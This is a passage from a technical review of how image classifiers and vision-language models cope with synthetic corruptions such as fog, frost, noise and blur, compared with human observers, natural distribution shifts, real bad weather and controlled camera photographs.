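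The human experiments used sixteen categories, far fewer than ImageNet's thousand. A person may recognise a dog through frost, but ImageNet-C requires the exact breed, out of more than a hundred, and the frost may have hidden the markings that distinguish them. The human results therefore show that corrupted pictures usually keep their broad category, but not how many keep enough detail to identify the exact ImageNet label. Human scores from these experiments are also not directly comparable with network scores on ImageNet-C, because confusing two breeds counts as an error only in the benchmark.

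People have seen real frost, so their success on frosty pictures may partly reflect practice. Practice is a weaker explanation for their success on several of the laboratory distortions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people had never seen many of the exact manipulations, yet their accuracy held up well. The practice trials in the 2021 experiments used only undistorted pictures, so the observers did not learn to handle the distortions there either. But broad visual experience may make people more tolerant of unfamiliar changes in general, as large training sets seem to have done for networks.

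If robustness to distorted pictures comes from experience, people may need less experience than networks do. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, cite an earlier study by Huber and others in which children were robust to distorted pictures after seeing far less than networks do. They tried to give people and networks the same experience. They generated three families of artificial objects that nobody had seen before and showed 12 adults 36 pictures of them, with feedback after each answer. The participants then classified 51 new pictures without feedback, and repeated this cycle of training and testing for a total of six rounds. Six networks already trained on ImageNet learned from the same pictures.

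The networks needed about as many examples as the people did, but they became good at the training pictures before new ones, while people improved on both together. This suggests that people and networks generalise differently even from matched examples, although the evidence is thin. The researchers excluded five of the 12 participants, mostly because they showed no sign of learning, and none of the pictures was corrupted. Training on ImageNet is also a rough substitute for an adult's experience of solid objects. As Huber and colleagues note, people usually learn from continuous information through several senses, mostly without labels.

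### Adversarially robust classifiers and human categories

A classifier may resist changes to a picture and still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using two convolutional networks and two transformers, all ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

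They searched for images that two of these networks would assign to different categories with high confidence. For each search they picked two networks and two categories, such as lion and race car. An image generator produced many candidates, and a search program gradually adjusted the generator's input until one network gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Because the generator was trained on photographs, the images contained object-like forms instead of meaningless patterns. Repeating the search for every pair of networks and many pairs of categories produced 1,008 images.

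Sixty people then saw some of these images and chose between the two categories without a time limit. Ten people judged each image, and the majority opinion of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. On the images designed to target it, each network's predictions matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This was true even for answers that people had marked as certain.

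The 50% average is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two target networks gave opposite answers on each image, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The networks' individual scores are more informative, and no network did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues show with a simulation that a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86% on these images, and the other networks would have scored lower as a result.

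Tests on 17 other adversarially robust networks avoid this problem, because those networks were not used to make or select the images. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but clearly below the 81.3% agreement between two people. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not reliably agree more with people.

The percentages show that a network can be robust to one kind of change and still have categories that differ from people's. They don't indicate how often such networks fail in fog or frost, because these images are not corrupted photographs and a search for disagreement finds unusually difficult cases. In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues had already found that stronger adversarial training made networks rely more on shape, as people do, but also made them more vulnerable to random noise and other degradations.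 Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. These results are a reason not to treat adversarial robustness as a sign of human-like vision in general.

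## What the wrong answers and internal representations show

Neither accuracy nor error consistency depends on which wrong answer a network gives. Yet a network that mistakes a husky for a wolf seems to have recognised more about the animal than one that mistakes it for a bottle. Several groups have therefore looked for causes of the failures in the wrong answers and in the features networks use to compute them.

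### The distance between two classes

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". In simplified form, a husky is a dog, a dog is a canine, and a canine is a carnivore. The chain continues through "mammal" and "animal" up to "object". A wolf is also a canine. A bottle is a container, a container is an artefact, and an artefact is an object.

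*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) grades a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that includes both the true class and the answer. For husky and wolf this is "canine", two steps above "husky", while for husky and bottle it is "object", six steps above. A mistake of height 6 is much more than three times as bad as one of height 2, because the number of classes in a category grows exponentially with its height. If every category had two subcategories, a mistake of height 2 would stay within a group of 4 classes and a mistake of height 6 within a group of 64.

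Path similarity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the number of steps on the shortest path between two classes. Husky and wolf are three steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3, while husky and bottle are nine steps apart, so theirs is 1/9.

Averaging such grades over a network's mistakes can make a worse network look better. Suppose one network makes ten mistakes of height 6, and another makes the same ten plus ten more of height 2. The second network is worse, but its average is 4 instead of 6. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports that methods designed to produce milder mistakes had mostly lowered their averages this way, by adding mild mistakes. Averaging over all pictures, with a zero for each correct answer, avoids this problem, but *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out that a network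 can then improve its score simply by making fewer mistakes of any kind. Corruption adds many mistakes at once, so both problems affect comparisons between clean and corrupted pictures.

Even a perfect measure of how far a wrong answer is from the true class would not identify the cause of the mistake. A network might call a husky a wolf because fog hid the markings that distinguish them, because fog shifted the network's features slightly across the nearest class boundary, or because the network had always relied on snowy backgrounds to identify wolves. A distant answer such as "bottle" could mean that the corruption left no evidence, in which case any observer would usually guess far from the truth, or that noise badly distorted the network's features.

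ImageNet has so many dog breeds that even a random wrong answer about a husky names another dog about one time in ten. WordNet organizes classes by meaning rather than appearance, so a lemon and a tennis ball are far apart in it even though they look alike in a blurred picture.

### Answers that collapse onto one class

In their 2018 experiments with 16 categories, Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture with strong uniform noise, whatever the picture showed. With phase noise, it favoured "dog" and "bird". They measured such preferences by the entropy of the answers,

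$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that name category $i$. The test contained equally many pictures of each category. An observer who uses all 16 answers equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum, and one who always answers "bottle" has an entropy of 0. An even split between "dog" and "bird" gives 1 bit. If half the answers are "bottle" and the rest are spread evenly over the other categories, the entropy is about 2.95 bits.

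The entropy of all three networks' answers fell as the pictures became harder to recognise, while people kept using the categories about equally. But entropy doesn't measure correctness. Someone who guessed at random would also score close to 4 bits.

The collapse is consistent with a mismatch in image statistics, because the wrong answers depend on the corruption rather than the object. Geirhos and colleagues report that the network's preferred answer changed with the distortion and that class frequency only partly explained it. The network was therefore not simply defaulting to its most common category when it lacked evidence. Information loss alone does not explain why it favored "bottle" under uniform noise and "dog" under phase noise.

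The strongest noise did destroy evidence, though. It pushed 44% of the pixels past black or white, and the program cut their values off at those limits. The figure was 17% at the second-strongest setting and zero at the six weaker ones. The result also doesn't rule out that the noise misled the network by resembling a texture it associates with bottles.

The scoring method also affects what "bottle" means here. ResNet-152 computes probabilities for a thousand classes, and Geirhos and colleagues kept only those belonging to the 16 categories. "Bottle" was the strongest of these categories, but the network's first choice among all thousand classes may have been something else.

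In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar preference in a small network, a ResNet-56, which they tested class by class on CIFAR-10-C. Under Gaussian noise, the network was far more accurate on one class than on the others, and it wrongly assigned many pictures of other classes to it. The paper gives only the number of the class, 7, which is "frog" in the dataset's usual order.

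High accuracy on noisy frogs doesn't show that the network understands frogs especially well, because a network that labeled every image "frog" would get all the frogs right and everything else wrong. In another experiment, Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the usual weight in training. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, presumably because the network now labeled many other things as cats.

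The pattern of mistakes was different on clean pictures. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies, and the network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. Benz and colleagues attribute this to features that the two classes share. The same classes were also hard for several network designs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the pictures. Shared features can explain confusion in both directions, but not why noise leads the network to assign so many pictures to a single class.

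The network was least accurate on dogs under most of the other corruptions, by a wide margin under frost and pixelation, but least accurate on cats under adversarial perturbations. Frost may obscure dogs more than cats, or it may only make the network answer "cat" more often, which would lower accuracy on dogs but not on cats. The size of the overall losses is also uncertain, because the paper lists eight average accuracies for nine conditions.

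### Mistake severity over nineteen corruptions

In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus used CIFAR-100-C, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They measured how often a network's wrong answers fell in the correct group. A random wrong answer would do so about 4% of the time (4 in 99). Measuring the mistakes by WordNet path similarity instead gave almost identical trends.

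The researchers compared three ResNet-50s. The first had ordinary training, and the second trained on pictures adversarially perturbed to cause any wrong answer. For the third, they perturbed each picture towards one of the five classes closest to its true class in WordNet, and split the label equally between the true class and the target. They then gave this network further ordinary training. The table shows on how many of the 19 corruptions each network's wrong answers were the closest of the three to the true class.

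| Training | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 6 |
| Semantic, then ordinary | 8 | 9 |

At severity 5, the semantically trained network's mistakes were closer to the correct class than the ordinary network's on 15 of the 19 corruptions. Averaged over all corruptions, its mistakes were closer than those of both other networks at every severity except the mildest.

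Adversarial training's poor results at severity 1 are surprising. This training discourages a network from using "non-robust" features, patterns that help to classify pictures but that people hardly notice, so one would expect the remaining features to be closer to human ones and to lead to more sensible mistakes. Yet in tests on adversarially perturbed pictures, semantic training also did no better than ordinary training until Abreu and colleagues added the final stage of ordinary training. They suggest that this stage let the network use non-robust features again, now arranged so that related classes lie close together.

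If they are right, a network can make sensible-looking mistakes based on cues that no person would use. The final stage also gave the third network 50% more training than the other two. The extra training alone is an unlikely explanation, because a network trained for equally long but without an ordinary stage did not match the ordinary network.

These comparisons cover only the pictures a network gets wrong, so they can be distorted like any other average over mistakes. A network that turned many correct answers into near misses would look better on them, even though it had become less accurate. At high severity, where all networks make many more mistakes, the figures are most useful alongside accuracy.

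### Shrinking variance in CLIP

The features a classifier computes just before its answer may reveal more than the wrong answer. CLIP represents each picture as an embedding, a vector of numbers scaled to length 1. It does the same for a short text about each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's.

Bao, Deng and He, in *Mint*, measured how corruption changes the spread of these embeddings. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$, $\bar z_c$ the average for class $c$, $\bar z$ the average for all pictures, $C$ the number of classes and $N_c$ the number of pictures in class $c$. For equally large classes, their two measures are

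$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac1C\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac1C\sum_c\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2.$$

The variance between classes is large when the embeddings of different classes lie far apart, and the variance within classes is large when the embeddings of pictures of the same class differ. Both shrank as severity increased for all fifteen corruptions, so the embeddings of corrupted pictures became more alike whatever the pictures showed. Over 76 settings on CIFAR-100-C (fifteen corruptions at five severities, plus clean pictures), accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the variance between classes and 0.86 with the variance within them.

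To explain this, Bao and colleagues use a simplified model with two classes. An embedding contains class features of strength $m$ and irrelevant features, such as the background, of strength $r$. A corruption of severity $s$ adds a pattern that all the corrupted pictures share, of strength $s^2g$, and random noise, of strength $s^2n$. After scaling to length 1,

$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{m}{m+r+s^2(g+n)},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{r+s^2n}{m+r+s^2(g+n)}.$$

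With the invented values $m=4$, $r=4$, $g=6$ and $n=2$, the variances are as follows.

| Severity $s$ | Between classes | Within classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The class features keep their original strength of 4 throughout but make up a shrinking share of the embedding. On this account, fog leaves the evidence of a dog intact but adds so much "fogginess" to the embedding that the evidence counts for less. A shared pattern could also produce lopsided answers like ResNet-152's bottles, if it resembled one class's text more than the others.

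But the model assumes that the class features survive, so it cannot show that they do. The class averages would also move closer together if a corruption erased the objects. The high correlation doesn't show that the features survive either, because $V_{\text{between}}$ uses the true labels and is close to a direct measure of how well CLIP separates the classes.

Adapting CLIP to corrupted images provides better evidence. Bao and colleagues adjusted its normalization layers to separate the images that CLIP had put in different classes, without using true labels. On CIFAR-100-C, this raised both accuracy and the variance between the true classes. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 59.0% under Gaussian noise, from 66.7% to 75.2% in fog and from 72.3% to 78.9% in frost. Many of the images CLIP had misclassified must therefore have kept usable evidence of their class. Some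 of the gain may come from changes to the text embeddings rather than better image features, since the method also moves each class's text embedding towards the average embedding of the images CLIP assigns to that class.

*Uniformity First* draws a different conclusion from a related measure. It treats an even spread of embeddings over all directions as a sign that they preserve more information about the pictures. But in the model of Bao and colleagues, a strong shared pattern crowds the embeddings together even though the class features remain, so uneven spread is weak evidence of information loss.

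### Traces of compression and cameras

Bao and colleagues' explanation works only if the encoder, the part of a model that computes embeddings, records corruption as well as content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that many encoders record far subtler changes. For each of 47 unmodified encoders, they trained a linear classifier to predict from an image's embedding how the image had been processed. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for JPEG compression, which had six levels, and 33% of the time for sharpening and resizing.

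The encoders' representations also contained information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph, which hid almost everything about its subject, and tried to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Accuracy was above 20% for every vision-language encoder and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for random guessing.

These results complicate a claim in *Uniformity First*, which reports that text prompts describing the corruption did not restore CLIP's accuracy and attributes this to CLIP's inability to represent image quality well. CLIP-like encoders evidently represent some aspects of quality, but prompting with text may not make use of them.

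To find out whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test picture by a vote among the ten training pictures with the most similar embeddings. They varied which training pictures had been processed the same way as the test picture.

| Training pictures of the same class | Training pictures of other classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test picture | Same processing | Baseline |
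| Different | Different | Usually slightly below the baseline |
| Same | Different | Can rise markedly |
| Different | Same | Can fall markedly |

If all the training pictures are lightly compressed, a heavily compressed test picture of a husky is still most similar to the training huskies, because all the training pictures differ from it in the same way. But if only the training huskies are lightly compressed, the test picture may be more similar overall to a heavily compressed wolf. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and the type of interpolation used in resizing had hardly any. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive.

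Processing the training and test pictures differently therefore did little harm. The traces mattered when they coincided with class, and Ramos and colleagues had to assemble a separate training set for each test picture to make them coincide. ImageNet-C resembles the second row of the table, since it corrupts every test picture but no training pictures. Such subtle traces are therefore unlikely to explain the large losses on that benchmark, although fog and frost may leave much stronger ones.

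The result shows a form of semantic fragility, but how much it matters depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour vote uses the whole embedding, whereas a trained classifier could learn to give the compression features little weight.

In a second experiment, which added no processing to the images, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. An encoder that almost always found the match when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query could fall below 85% when they came from the same type. In that case, the wrong candidates shared the query's camera traces and the match did not.

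Ramos and colleagues suspect that the traces come partly from the way vision-language encoders are trained. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from heavily altered copies of pictures, were the least affected. Adding such alterations to the training of a vision-language encoder also weakened the traces. The researchers could not be certain of the cause, because many of the large models have private training data.

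### Changes in confidence

A corruption can also alter how strongly a model favours an answer without changing the answer. Sui, Li and colleagues studied this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), using BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They gave 13 vision-language models each question with a clean picture and with versions corrupted in 19 ways at five severities, and compared the models' scores for the options. They chose questions on which three small models' answers varied with severity, so the results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

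Their main measure is the gap between a model's confidence and the correctness of its answer. The gap is 1 minus the confidence for a correct answer, and the confidence itself for a wrong one. If a model's confidence in the correct option falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows the average changes. Entropy here measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over a question's options, on a scale from 0 to 1.

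| Answer before and after corruption | Share of cases | Change in gap | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 39.9% | +0.019 | +0.029 |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 | +0.106 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8% | −0.516 | +0.012 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 | +0.012 |

Sui and colleagues warn of "silent degradation", in which a model still answers correctly but with less confidence. Where the answer stayed correct, confidence fell by only about 2 percentage points on average, though larger falls on some questions may have been offset by rises on others. Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, because an observer should be less sure what an object is when fog hides part of it.

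About 10% of the answers that had been wrong became right under corruption, but this doesn't show that corruption helped the models see. On a question with four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer is right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues also interpret these corrections as unstable. They found that stronger corruption increased both the apparent improvement on questions the models had gotten wrong and the damage to answers that had been right. Blur did the most damage to previously right answers.

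The most revealing cases are those in which a right answer became wrong. Given how the gap is defined, its average change of 0.679 means that a model's initial confidence in the old answer and its later confidence in the new one add up to 1.679 on average. Even if the models had been completely certain at first, their average confidence in the wrong answer would still be about 68%. These scores are scaled to add up to 1 and are not reliable probabilities, but an observer who knew that the evidence had gone would spread them far more evenly across the classes.

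We would expect such confidence if corruption shifted a model's features towards another class, or if the model followed a misleading cue. It could also occur when corruption removes information, because networks can be very confident about unrecognisable pictures.

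## Synthetic corruptions compared with real conditions

If a network errs in artificial fog because it has a weak grasp of the object classes, it should also err in real fog and on clear photographs in which the objects look unusual. If it errs only because of the particular way the fog program shifts image statistics, its score on synthetic fog may not predict its performance on either. Some researchers have tested networks on real versions of the benchmark's conditions, such as blur, snow or bad exposure. Others have used natural changes that no corruption program imitates, such as a new viewpoint, an odd background or a drawing in place of a photograph.

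### Four sets of unaltered pictures

Most tests of the second kind use one of four collections.

| Test set | Pictures | Main difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure | None intended |
| ObjectNet | Household and other objects, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's | Viewpoint and background |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites | Its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
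| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | Texture and style |

People name the objects in ImageNetV2 about as accurately as those in the original ImageNet test set, but networks are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2. According to a later analysis, most of that drop came from a bias in how the new photographs were selected, which left 3.6 points unexplained.

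Results on ImageNet-A need the most careful interpretation. A ResNet-50 scores almost zero on it, but only because the makers chose pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs also score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The set therefore partly measures how well a network avoids ResNet-50's particular mistakes.

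### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some measure meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data.

They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose network A gets 80% right on ordinary photographs and 75% on a changed set, while network B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the changed set, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore ask what an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would have scored. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the changed set and $\beta$ the expected score, the effective robustness of network $f$ is

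$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

$\beta$ comes from converting every accuracy to the logarithm of its odds and fitting a straight line through the ordinary networks. In the simplest case, the change divides every network's odds of a correct answer by the same number. If it halves them, an accuracy of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) falls to 66.7% (2 to 1), and an accuracy of 90% (9 to 1) falls to 81.8% (4.5 to 1). Network A is then 8.3 points better than expected, and network B is 5.8 points worse.

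A network can have high effective robustness and still be useless if its special training ruined its accuracy everywhere. So the paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the difference in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ between a network with that training and the same network without it.

Adversarial training shows why it is necessary to measure both effective robustness and accuracy relative to an ordinary network. Taori and colleagues used video clips to compare each network's accuracy on a chosen frame with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

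### How little carried over in 2020

Clean accuracy predicted the ordinary networks' scores almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 to two decimals, and on ObjectNet the $r^2$ was 0.95. Most special training methods left networks on the same line as the ordinary ones. The main exceptions had trained on much more data, and even their gains were small and irregular.

Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, averaged over 38 kinds, with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. When they used adversarial attacks instead of synthetic corruptions, the correlation was −0.05. They report similar conclusions for their other natural test sets. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian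 blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average did, but training on those corruptions did not make networks noticeably more robust on the new photographs.

The correlation of 0.24 is less damning than it looks. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies so little that, with some measurement error, it can't correlate strongly with anything. Among the networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the best value is about 2 points. ImageNetV2 is also a poor test of semantic fragility because its photographs come from the same kind of source as ImageNet's, so texture and background cues remain about as useful to a network that relies on them. ObjectNet is a better test, so the similar result there counts for more.

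In the study, several training methods made networks much better on corrupted pictures but no better on new clean ones. If those methods had given the networks a firmer grasp of their classes, accuracy on the new clean pictures should have improved too. The errors that such training fixes therefore seem to come from a mismatch between the statistics of the training images and those of the corrupted ones. The study gives much less evidence about the errors that remain after this training, or about why networks fail without it.

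### Renditions, real blur and shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion. They made ImageNet-R and also collected 1,000 blurry photographs by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes plus the word "blurry". The table gives the percentage error of ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The synthetic column averages four of ImageNet-C's blurs. The test sets cover different numbers of classes, so figures can be compared down a column but not across a row.

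| Training | Clean photographs | Synthetic blur | Real blur | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Stylized pictures | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
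| Adversarial | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

Training a network with both DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its error on real blur by 7 points and on renditions by almost 11. Better general accuracy can't explain these gains, because the network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on clean photographs. Taori and colleagues analysed the same network and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The two groups' data agree here, and Taori and colleagues' summary, "little to no transfer", is too strong for renditions.

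Yet only about a third of the 20-point gain on synthetic blur carried over to real blur, where scores rose by 7 points. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled pictures, raised scores by only 6 points on synthetic blur but by nearly 4 on real blur. Small differences in the real-blur column mean little, since a score based on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

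One reason for the partial transfer may be that real blur has several causes. Becker and colleagues point out that defocus depends on the aperture and the object's distance, motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and smoothing depends on the camera's software. A network may classify images correctly under one kind of blur and fail under another that looks much the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but the only real corruption they tested was blur, not fog, frost, snow or sensor noise. Two of their other test sets gave the opposite result.

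In one test, networks learned to sort Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts into 20 kinds of business, using photographs taken in North America in 2019. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of similar pictures, 28.6% of pictures from an older camera and 56.7% of pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. A second test used fashion photographs that varied in the size of the clothes, the zoom, the viewpoint and how much of the clothing was hidden. An ordinary network's score for finding the garments fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1 out of 100. With AugMix it fell from 80.4 to 57.3, a drop about as large.

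French shopfronts have different architecture and design, and no change in texture or contrast would teach a network what they look like. On ImageNet-A, DeepAugment and AugMix similarly raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%. The methods that work on ImageNet-C thus help when a natural change alters texture and local image statistics, but do little when it alters the object's form or surroundings.

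Renditions are hard to place in this division because they change the image statistics a great deal but also remove an object's usual material, such as fur or metal. Training on strange pictures may have improved results on ImageNet-R by making the network rely less on natural texture, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, or by making its features more stable under unfamiliar colours and patterns. Even the best network in the table misclassified more than half of the renditions, compared with 8% of photographs of the same 200 classes.

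### Real fog, snow and night

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison using street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. All the networks had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. The tests used Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. Each network was scored by the average overlap between the regions it predicted and the true ones.

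The table shows how closely the synthetic and real scores correlate across networks.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. The other rows support this less strongly. Synthetic snow did well even though it does not look much like real snow. Synthetic fog did badly, perhaps because it ignores distance, which matters a great deal in views down a street. The low figure for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness program makes pictures lighter, not darker.

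Oddly, frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog affect networks in moderately similar ways. The difference may also be due to chance. The study lists only 26 combinations of network designs for Cityscapes, so the measured correlation of 0.35 for synthetic fog is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.65. The range for frost is roughly 0.4 to 0.85, which overlaps with it.

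A high correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lose. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow, their accuracies in the two conditions would still be perfectly correlated.

### How far the results conflict

Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 in effective robustness, which is what remains after subtracting the performance that clean accuracy predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76, but they compared raw scores and did not control for how well each network segments clean pictures. Their networks date from 2015 to 2023, and newer networks tend to do better on everything.

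A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let $r_{sw}$ be the correlation between synthetic and real-weather scores, and let $r_{sc}$ and $r_{wc}$ be the correlations of each with the clean score. The correlation that remains between networks of equal clean accuracy is

$$r_{sw\cdot c}=\frac{r_{sw}-r_{sc}\,r_{wc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{wc}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{sc}$ and $r_{wc}$ were both 0.87, their product would be 0.757, and the correlation remaining from the original 0.759 would be close to zero. If both were 0.6, the remaining correlation would be 0.62. The paper does not report these two values, so either outcome is possible.

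Clean accuracy may not fully determine how well a network performs in real conditions. The brightness corruption is mild, so a network's score on it should be close to its clean score. If clean accuracy determined performance in real conditions, the brightness score should predict the night score well, but it hardly does. Some networks may perform better in difficult conditions because of their design, whatever their clean accuracy. Comparing networks within one family of designs would help settle this.

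ACDC also contains real versions of conditions that the corruptions were meant to imitate, while ImageNetV2 contains no bad weather. ACDC's task is segmentation, which requires exact outlines that weather blurs or hides, whereas a classifier can often do without them.

These findings are largely compatible. Networks that do well on synthetic corruptions tend to do well in real bad weather, at least in street scenes, so the synthetic test is useful for choosing among existing networks. But a training method that raises the synthetic score may not raise the real one by a similar amount. Yang and colleagues' filter selection, for example, helped most networks far more on synthetically corrupted street scenes than in real bad weather.

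### Photographs taken with a controlled camera

In a laboratory, researchers can change only the conditions and keep the object, viewpoint and background fixed, which isn't possible with photographs collected from the web. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

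A screen gives off its own light, however, which limits the effect of the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore added ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the newer set shows printed pictures instead of a monitor, under six kinds of lighting instead of two.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the original pictures and on both sets of photographs. "Auto" means the camera set the exposure automatically, and "manual" is the average accuracy over 27 fixed combinations of settings.

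| Network | Originals | ES, auto | ES, manual | Diverse, auto | Diverse, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| SwinV2-B, a transformer | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2-g, a very large transformer | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

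These losses are large, given that only the light and camera settings changed. The manual columns overstate the networks' weakness, because some combinations of settings produce almost black or white pictures in which no observer could name the object. The automatic exposures are better evidence. DINOv2-g recognised 84.3% of them in ImageNet-ES, so at least half of these photographs contained usable information that ResNet-50 missed.

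The second row suggests that training on synthetic alterations can help a great deal on photos from real cameras. DeepAugment and AugMix raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 points on automatic exposures in both sets, but by only 1 point on the originals. However, Baek and colleagues list this network as also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which might account for part of the gain. The listing may be a mistake, since Hendrycks and colleagues, who released the network, treat that pre-training and the two augmentation methods as separate experiments.

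The 2024 study also includes a test that supports the opposite conclusion. Baek and colleagues gave a trained ResNet-50 a little more training with different kinds of altered pictures, then measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C and on the ImageNet-ES photographs taken with manual camera settings.

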